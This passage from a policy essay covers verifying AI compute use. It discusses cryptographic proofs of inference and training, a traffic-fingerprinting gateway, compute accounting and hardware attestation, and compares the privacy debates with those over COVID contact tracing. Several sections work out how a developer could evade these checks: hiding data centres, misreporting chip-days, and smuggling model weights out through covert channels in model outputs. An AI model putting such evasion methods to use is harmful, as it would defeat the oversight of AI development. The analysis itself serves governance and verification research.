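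Generating a proof is still far more expensive than running the model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) tested an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a text of 4,096 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes) took 92.5 seconds on one chip and cost 6.4 cents. Across Solberg's tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Sable does not hide the parameters completely, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Solberg recommends it only for open-weight models.

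FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the parameters. Solberg reports that it has handled a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an eight-chip server needs to read the same text.

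These systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips normally calculate with rounded decimals, so the developer has to convert the model first. Sable's converted 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A valid proof may therefore apply to the converted model but not to the original.

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, a proof covering 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds, not counting the time to commit to the parameters. If the developer trained such a model on a trillion tokens and proved every piece in turn at this speed, the proofs would take about 8,000 years:

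10^12 ÷ 512 ≈ 1.95 billion pieces

1.95 billion × 130.6 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^11 seconds

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. Using more chips would finish the proof sooner but would not reduce the total computing required, so any practical method has to check only a sample of the run.

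Sampling is also much faster for checking single answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for Llama-2-7B, which took 388 seconds, with a method that commits to every intermediate result and then reveals a few. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. But this method doesn't check the whole computation, and it gives up some secrecy because the verifier sees the revealed results and some of the model's parameters.

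### Recording the work and re-running samples

During training, a developer can regularly save the model's parameters and publish a hash of each copy, along with hashes of the training data. Afterwards, the verifier randomly picks some of the intervals between copies. For each one, someone loads the starting copy, repeats the training steps and checks that the result's hash matches the next published one. The developer cannot choose which intervals to show, and it would have to fake a large part of the run to gain much from cheating.

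Anyone who repeats the steps to check them sees the parameters and the data. Ansari describes a proposal to repeat them on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues likewise suggest small clusters that both sides can physically guard. The cluster would report only whether the results matched.

Repeating a step on the same chips can also give a slightly different result, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Any difference changes the hash. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing the chips to calculate in a fixed order slowed the training of a small Llama model by 1.6% to 8.2%.

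Their own design replaces the neutral cluster with zero-knowledge proofs of the sampled steps. For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that fixed-order calculation and hashing would cost $2–10 million. Each copy of the parameters would take about 810 gigabytes, so storing the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, a small amount for such a data centre. These figures exclude the cost of the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible in about 36 months. It would not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, both of which are common among the most capable models.

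A developer could also publish hashes for a training run that never happened, to disguise what its chips were doing. The design therefore includes devices on the network that record traffic between the machines independently of the developer.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

The verifier will not trust a recording device that the developer built, and the developer will not let the verifier's device read all its traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that needs no processor trusted by both sides. All cables between the data centre and the outside world would pass through it.

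1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message in which the developer could hide information, such as arbitrary numbers in its header. It releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.

2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer stores the contents.

3. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes. The developer sends the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks them against the hashes and against the work the developer declared.

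Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two copies, let each side watch the other's equipment. The developer can confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the developer has not altered them. These splitters have no processor and run no software that could be used to deceive anyone.

The developer and the verifier both contribute to the random numbers that overwrite the headers. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If the developer chose 0110 and the verifier 1011, the gateway would write 1 wherever the digits differed and 0 wherever they matched, giving 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

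The verifier needs surprisingly few samples. If 0.1% of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 random checks include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

This holds for any number of records, but it depends on the share that are false. If only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a developer that misreports much of its work but miss a rare, important message.

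The gateway also cannot stop a secret computation inside the building. It can only make it hard to get the results out, and the model's own answers remain a way to do that. Re-running an answer has to allow for small rounding differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case for a data centre with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

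200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a developer could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the chips calculate exactly the same way every time would largely close this gap.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. A simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 billion. But other companies' equipment already processes traffic at such speeds. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave open how to make sure nobody installs another cable or a hidden radio.

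### Adding up the compute

Most of the methods described so far concern work that the developer has declared. The exceptions are guarantee processors, which would record everything their chips did, and the gateway, which would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building. In compute accounting, a verifier looks for undeclared work in a known data centre by subtracting the total declared use from the centre's capacity and checking whether the remainder would have been enough for a forbidden run.

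Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s and the verifier checks a 90-day period. The capacity is 20,000 × 90 = 1,800,000 chip-days.

| Use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Answering users' questions | 1,300,000 |
| One training run | 250,000 |
| Small experiments | 120,000 |
| Repairs | 50,000 |
| Total declared | 1,720,000 |
| Unexplained | 80,000 |

The declared training run used about 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of the chips' peak speed, so it was below the limit of 10^25. For the unexplained time, the verifier should assume an efficient cheat. With 8-bit numbers, an H100's peak speed is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, and 60% of that would be very good for a large run:

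80,000 × 86,400 seconds × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.6 ≈ 0.82 × 10^25 FLOP

Even then, a hidden run could not have reached the limit, and the verifier has learned this without seeing any code.

The result depends on the declared figures being accurate. If answering questions really took 1,250,000 chip-days, the developer would have had 130,000 to spare, enough for 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Overstating one figure by 4% would have hidden a forbidden run. The verifier therefore has to re-run samples of the declared work and measure how long they take. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the total with power-meter readings, but they list predicting a workload's efficiency and power use as an unsolved problem.

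The remainders also add up over time, because a developer could pause a hidden run, save its parameters and continue in the next quarter. Two quarters with 80,000 unexplained chip-days each would allow 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The problem is worse in larger data centres: with 200,000 chips, the same unexplained share of 4.4% would allow about eight times the limit in a single quarter.

Undeclared chips defeat the calculation completely. Suppose the developer has another 5,000 H100s in a building the verifier does not know about. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, working with 16-bit numbers, they could perform:

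5,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The hidden run would exceed the limit, yet the first data centre's accounts would still balance. Smugglers may have taken far more than 5,000 chips into China, so it is plausible that this many could go missing. Location checks can reveal that a registered chip has disappeared, but not what it is being used for. The hidden chips might not need to be in one building. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet links.

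### How ready the methods are

In April 2026, Ansari sorted hardware methods into four groups: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. This classification predates the Gemini test and does not cover Cankaya and colleagues' gateway.

| Method | Ansari's rating | What existed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable | Long experience with nuclear sites |
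| Attestation in general | Near-term with commercial hardware; requires research to withstand a state | Products that protect a rack of 72 chips |
| Attesting what a workload did | Requires research | Evaluations of GPT-2 and a Gemini model |
| Proof of training | Requires research | Proofs of short samples, for models with up to 13 billion parameters |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires research | Published designs |
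| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research | Counters meant for debugging |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

The methods a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari thinks the time to develop them is limited, because governments can demand special features in AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones.

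Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification so that states don't have to depend on any single method. Each layer should eventually be able to detect violations without the others. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that watch the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, and they can also uncover a hidden data centre, since somebody has to build and run it. How well these two methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

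### Whom each method requires one to trust

With protected hardware, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer to guard the keys that certify its chips and not to help the developer cheat. A regulator might reasonably accept this at home, where Intel or Nvidia would risk a great deal by lying for one customer. This trust is harder to establish between rival states. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, so China is unlikely to accept a statement just because it was signed with a key that Nvidia certified. The open design of Petrie and colleagues would help, but someone still has to confirm that the factory built what the design shows. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique good enough to confirm this against a highly capable opponent.

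With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not a manufacturer. Anthropic has a computer-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but has only tested the programs that carry it out. The verifier also has to trust that the developer has submitted proofs for all its runs.

With recording and sampling, each side can use its own devices at the gateway and watch the other's. Both still have to trust the guards who make sure no other cable leaves the building. They have to trust the facility that re-runs the samples even more, because it receives the developer's secrets and the verifier acts on its results.

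Compute accounting is only as reliable as the list of chips. At home, a government can compile that list from sales records and inspections. To find a data centre hidden by a rival state, it would depend heavily on its own intelligence agencies, and other countries would find it hard to check their reports.

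## How far the comparison with contact tracing holds

Writers on AI governance usually compare it with something other than contact tracing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens the private monitoring of AI workloads to the privacy techniques in nuclear weapons agreements, and Ansari looks for lessons in the monitoring of bank transactions, medicines and aviation safety. Nobody seems to have published a developed comparison with the dispute of 2020, so the argument below is a reconstruction:

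1. Monitoring works only if the people being monitored cooperate.

2. They cooperate only if they trust the system.

3. A system earns more trust if it keeps their data away from any central body.

4. AI monitoring resembles contact tracing in these respects.

5. AI monitoring should therefore keep data away from any central body.

### Cooperation, trust and design

Voluntary apps depended heavily on cooperation, because their coverage grew with the square of uptake. Israel and South Korea needed much less, because they took location data from phone companies without asking the phones' owners. Governments can likewise impose AI monitoring by law or as a condition of buying chips, but compulsion gives people a reason to cheat. The security engineer Ross Anderson, who advised on the first NHS app, predicted in *Contact Tracing in the Real World* (2020) that hardly anyone would have an incentive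 to use a voluntary app, while users of a compulsory one would try to defeat it. He expected the worst cheating with electronic immunity certificates. An export licence that depends on a location check creates a similar incentive to cheat. A government can therefore monitor AI without consent only if its methods work against people who resist them.

*Lessons from the App Store* (Mevsimler, 2023), a review of evidence from 34 countries for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that people's acceptance of tracing apps and digital vaccine passports depended on whether they trusted their government and thought the technology worked. But more than 90% of Singapore's population used TraceTogether once they needed it to enter shops, whatever they thought of the minister's broken assurance. Similarly, an AI developer that distrusts its regulator will still file its reports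 if it would otherwise lose its chips. Trust matters more between states, because nobody can force a major power to sign a treaty.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that decentralised designs earn more trust. British survey participants preferred a central system run by the health service. White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Privacy versus Public Health*, cite another survey in which people worried more about the leaks in a decentralised app, partly because technically skilled strangers could exploit them. Australia's centralised app and the second NHS app, which was decentralised, both had a headline uptake of 28%. If decentralisation earned more trust, we would expect the NHS app to have had higher uptake, but the two countries differed in many other ways, so the equal figures do not prove that design was irrelevant. Mevsimler found it unclear how the apps' technical properties had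 affected uptake.

AI companies may respond more to the design of a monitoring scheme than the public did to the design of contact tracing apps. Many people in Singapore thought that TraceTogether recorded their location, which it never did. A developer that spends $100 million on a training run has engineers who can read a protocol and lawyers who can work out who might demand the data. They will notice if a monitoring scheme would let an official copy the model's parameters.

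A better reason for such designs, which does not depend on trust, is that nobody can demand a central record that does not exist. This applies to customer lists, chip registers and logs of conversations, whether or not the people in them have thought about the design.

### Where the cases differ

A contact tracing app could succeed even if some people refused it. With 95% uptake, it would have covered about 90% of contacts. Now suppose that 20 companies each own 20,000 H100 chips and that inspectors can monitor 19 of the companies, which covers 95% of the chips. The last company could still complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days at 40% utilisation. The company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse monitoring, so if the aim is to prevent any unlicensed run of that size, the inspectors may have achieved nothing.

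There are few enough large data centres that a government can post an inspector in each one and interview the staff, which would have been impossible with phones. However, some of the methods that protected phone users depend on having many participants. Suppose three developers use secure aggregation to publish the total compute they used, and the total is 10 units. A developer that used 5 knows that its two rivals used 5 between them. With only two developers, each could work out the other's figure exactly. Adding enough random noise to hide one developer's figure would make the total useless.

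The results also serve a different purpose. Ben learned from an exposure notification that he was at risk and decided for himself what to do, and no official needed his name. A report that somebody has exceeded a compute limit is useless without the developer's name. If the developer may lose its chips as a result, it must be able to challenge the report, so somebody has to keep the evidence until the dispute is over. Deleting everything after 14 days protected phone users, but in AI it would help developers who cheat and could leave an honest developer unable to clear itself.

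Most people who installed a tracing app wanted it to work. The designers worried about dishonest servers, eavesdroppers and pranksters, but no protocol stopped an infected person from leaving the phone at home. With AI chips, the main threat is this kind of evasion, such as a smuggler disconnecting a chip or a developer running a secret data centre.

Contact tracing may also have been unusually easy to reconcile with privacy. *Contact Tracing Apps*, an essay from the Vienna University of Technology, calls it a "rare case" in which the same design was best for effective warnings, privacy and ease of building. White and van Basshuysen disagree and think a central server could have warned people sooner, which would mean that protecting privacy delayed warnings even in contact tracing. The aims conflict more obviously in AI, since a server that deletes every conversation protects its users but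 also prevents investigators from connecting an attacker's requests.

### Which gatekeepers can refuse a government

Apple and Google could refuse Britain and France because neither government used the law to compel them. But Hoepman (2020), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, points out that companies such as these have given in to government pressure elsewhere by filtering search results, removing apps and moving cloud storage. Moving the storage gave the Chinese authorities much easier access to people's messages and email. Hoepman concludes that the privacy of exposure notification depended on both companies continuing to enforce their own rules, and outsiders could hardly check whether they did.

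Nvidia is in a weaker position, because it needs the US government's permission to export its most advanced chips to many countries. It announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its location software only days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company said it was working with Congress and the Trump administration. At the hearing on 3 December, senators from both parties asked Huang about smuggled chips and about sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of renting chips to Chinese customers, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The timing suggests that political pressure influenced the announcement, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest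 in showing that it can export chips safely.

| Gatekeeper | Whom it can refuse | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Governments that want a change to the phones' software but do not legislate | A state with a suitable law, or with a market they cannot afford to lose |
| Nvidia | Customers who reject its conditions | The US government, through export licences; China, to a lesser extent, as a buyer |
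| Cloud providers | Customers who fail their checks | The states where they operate; the US government, through the supply of chips |
| AI laboratories | Users, and officials who have no legal power to insist | Courts and the government at home |

AI laboratories can do little against a binding order. Anthropic disagreed with the US government's ban on foreign users in June 2026 but shut off both models the same day. OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million conversations in the New York Times case and lost. A promise of privacy is therefore weak if it depends on a company's willingness to resist its own government. Zero-retention contracts protected OpenAI's customers better because they left nothing to hand over.

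In 2020, Latvia had to accept the terms of two private companies. Governments outside the United States face a harder version of this problem, because a country such as Malaysia or Brazil has to deal with both Nvidia's terms and the American export rules behind them, and its voters have no influence over either.

### A laboratory with 100,000 chips

A laboratory with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation can perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The regulator can easily tell that such a laboratory is training large models, and hiding its name would serve no purpose. The regulator still needs to know which runs took place and whether the laboratory followed the rules.

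The developer should have to account for its compute and let a verifier re-run samples in a protected facility. The accounting has to be precise, because leaving even 1% of the chips' time unexplained over 90 days would leave 90,000 chip-days. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those would yield only about 0.31 × 10^25 FLOP, but a developer that cheated by using 8-bit numbers at 60% utilisation could get about 0.92 × 10^25, almost enough to reach the limit. Resident inspectors of the kind Amodei proposes could ask about the unexplained time.

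The most relevant lesson comes from Luca, a German guest-list app that encrypted its data but could not check why a health office wanted to unlock it. An inspector who wants to see training code should therefore need approval from a second body that can check the reason, and the laboratory should receive a record of every access. Inspectors can do most of their work without the public's conversations with AI models, so they should not have access to those conversations.

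### A start-up renting 800 chips

A start-up with 800 rented H100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a compute limit aimed at frontier models would hardly affect it. The American export rule might affect it, because the chips have a total processing performance of about 12.7 million, just over the rule's limit of 12 million. If the start-up had its headquarters in China, the operator of a data centre abroad would need a licence to supply the chips. The operator would not need a licence for a start-up from Jakarta, but would still have to investigate its owners.

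Here the lesson from contact tracing is to collect only what the purpose requires. The customer's name and chip-hours can stay with the cloud provider unless an official asks for them. A trusted company register could also sign a statement that the start-up's ultimate parent is not in a restricted country, so the founders would not have to give their investors' names to every provider. This would work only if BIS accepted the statement as due diligence, which the rule does not guarantee.

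This would not reveal everything a small company can do. Ansari cites research on how developers can build very capable models below the thresholds, for example by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data) or by reusing parts of several. A provider could detect this reliably only by looking at its customers' code, which would be a severe intrusion on thousands of harmless businesses. Testing a start-up's model before its public release, and accepting that some private experiments will go unnoticed, would be more proportionate.

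### A person running an open-weight model at home

Regulators looking for large training runs can ignore home computers with almost no loss, because they are far too slow for such runs, but regulators looking for misuse would miss a great deal. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer receives no queries, no provider rents out the chip, and nobody can require the user to prove their identity. Ansari treats home use as a limit on what the monitoring of commercial services can cover, and cites an argument that efficient open-weight models have made control through cloud providers partly obsolete.

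This also limits the benefit of monitoring everyone else. If a criminal can get the same help from a model run at home, reading the conversations of a commercial chatbot's users will not prevent the crime. Monitoring helps only when the commercial models have abilities that the open-weight ones lack, or when the criminal is careless.

A government would need software on home users' computers to monitor them, just as contact tracing needed apps on phones. People installed those apps voluntarily, but someone planning a crime would remove the monitoring software. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of an essay about protected hardware suggests that every new cutting-edge AI chip should run only approved software, as iPhones run only apps that Apple has approved. The rule would not cover existing chips, and whoever approved the software for new ones would have more power over computing than Apple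 had over contact tracing in 2020.

No form of routine monitoring fits this case well. Checks are better done before release, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards, since Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove built-in ones. After release, the police can still investigate a particular suspect and get a warrant to search their computer.

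### Two rival states

Contact tracing is least useful as a guide to agreements between rival states. A person who distrusted the NHS app could refuse to install it without losing much. A state that distrusts its rival has strong reasons both to want monitoring and to cheat if it thinks the rival is cheating. Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, because its inspectors also have to check facilities whose owners want to keep other secrets.

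One lesson that does carry over is that a method that is safe against a curious official may be useless against a government. Inria and the DP-3T team disagreed partly because they assumed different attackers. Two rival states have to assume the worst kind of attacker on both sides, so neither should have to rely on the other's chips or servers. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, which each side can check with its own equipment, meets this condition better than a statement signed with Nvidia's keys. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special verification hardware in each country's data centres and running private computations in one data centre that both sides have verified. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

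Hidden data centres would defeat all of this. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared compute from their work, and so does *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft system for rival states. When a reader objected that the two sides would at least need chip tracking they both trusted, its author agreed that the problem was very important but thought the solutions were more political than technical. A treaty would therefore need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers as well as cryptography.

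### The objection that privacy blinds oversight

White and van Basshuysen give the most developed argument that privacy protections in 2020 harmed public health. People with COVID-19 become infectious quickly, so an app should warn their contacts when symptoms begin instead of waiting for a test. This would produce many false reports, but a central server could identify them by following the contacts over time. If almost none of a person's contacts fell ill, the report was probably false, and the server could release the contacts from quarantine. A decentralised app cannot do this because nobody can link one report to the next.

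They compare the two designs to two ways of protecting a building from fire. A building made of fireproof material is safer than a flammable one with sprinklers, but engineers cannot always remove a hazard without losing something they need. In contact tracing, the same data was both dangerous and useful.

Britain abandoned its first app before anyone could test this idea nationally. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* found in a simulation that centralised tracing prevented more infections. But the simulation was set up so that a centralised system traced all contacts in one day and a decentralised one traced 80% in two days, so it cannot show whether centralised tracing is really faster or more complete.

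For AI, the objection is strongest when investigators don't know in advance what they are looking for. They can't write a yes-or-no question about a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, and an analyst who can read the full conversations might notice something that a fixed list of categories would miss. The objection is much weaker when the question is already clear, such as whether a chip is in an approved region.

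Without privacy protections, outside evaluators may also get no access at all. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, argue that these technologies could make outside scrutiny and auditing possible. Google let outsiders test a Gemini model on confidential questions without showing them the model's parameters. It would probably not have agreed to hand the parameters over, so the privacy protections allowed the evaluators to learn more than they otherwise could have.

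### The objection that privacy makes surveillance acceptable

Other critics fear that privacy protections could persuade people to accept surveillance. Anderson preferred contact tracing under open emergency powers because he thought it would be easier to end. He warned that officials could use some "privacy theater" to argue that an intrusive system was legal enough to keep. *The Processing goes far beyond "the app"* (2025), an analysis of Germany's decentralised app, mentions the risk that a society slowly gets used to surveillance.

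Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that privacy and verification may not conflict, because protected hardware could force every request through safety filters without anyone collecting the conversations. A reader of the LessWrong copy raised the same worry that came up over contact tracing, replying that there was "not much distance" between private monitoring and the kind that destroys privacy, and that governments would exploit any opening to get the second kind.

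Events after the pandemic support both sides. Mevsimler reports that India turned its tracing app, Aarogya Setu, into part of a new health data system, and that many countries kept infrastructure they could easily reuse. But Singapore dismantled its servers and Australia closed its app. Anderson's alternative did not reliably end sooner either, since Israel's phone tracking continued after the Supreme Court ruled against it.

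Hoepman describes how a small technical change could recreate much of a centralised system. An app built on exposure notification would only have to report every match secretly to a central server. The police could also find out who had been near a murder victim by reporting the victim's phone as infected. Officers in Mainz later used Luca in much the same way to find witnesses.

Designers can make the monitoring harder to expand. If a location server only needs a new setting to map every chip, officials can expand the monitoring overnight without anyone outside knowing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that tools for verifying compute could also enable far-reaching control of chips. It suggests limiting the regulator's power by having chip owners voluntarily send data for verification, instead of letting the regulator monitor the chips remotely. This would suit a developer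 that wants to prove its honesty, but smugglers would never volunteer, so checks on smuggling have to be compulsory and need other limits, such as an export licence that fixes what question the check may answer and an outside body that can see every change to the software.

The objection is strongest against monitoring conversations, because hundreds of millions of people could get used to it. Few people will ever own a chip that has to report its location, so a chip register is unlikely to change what the public expects from phones or the government.
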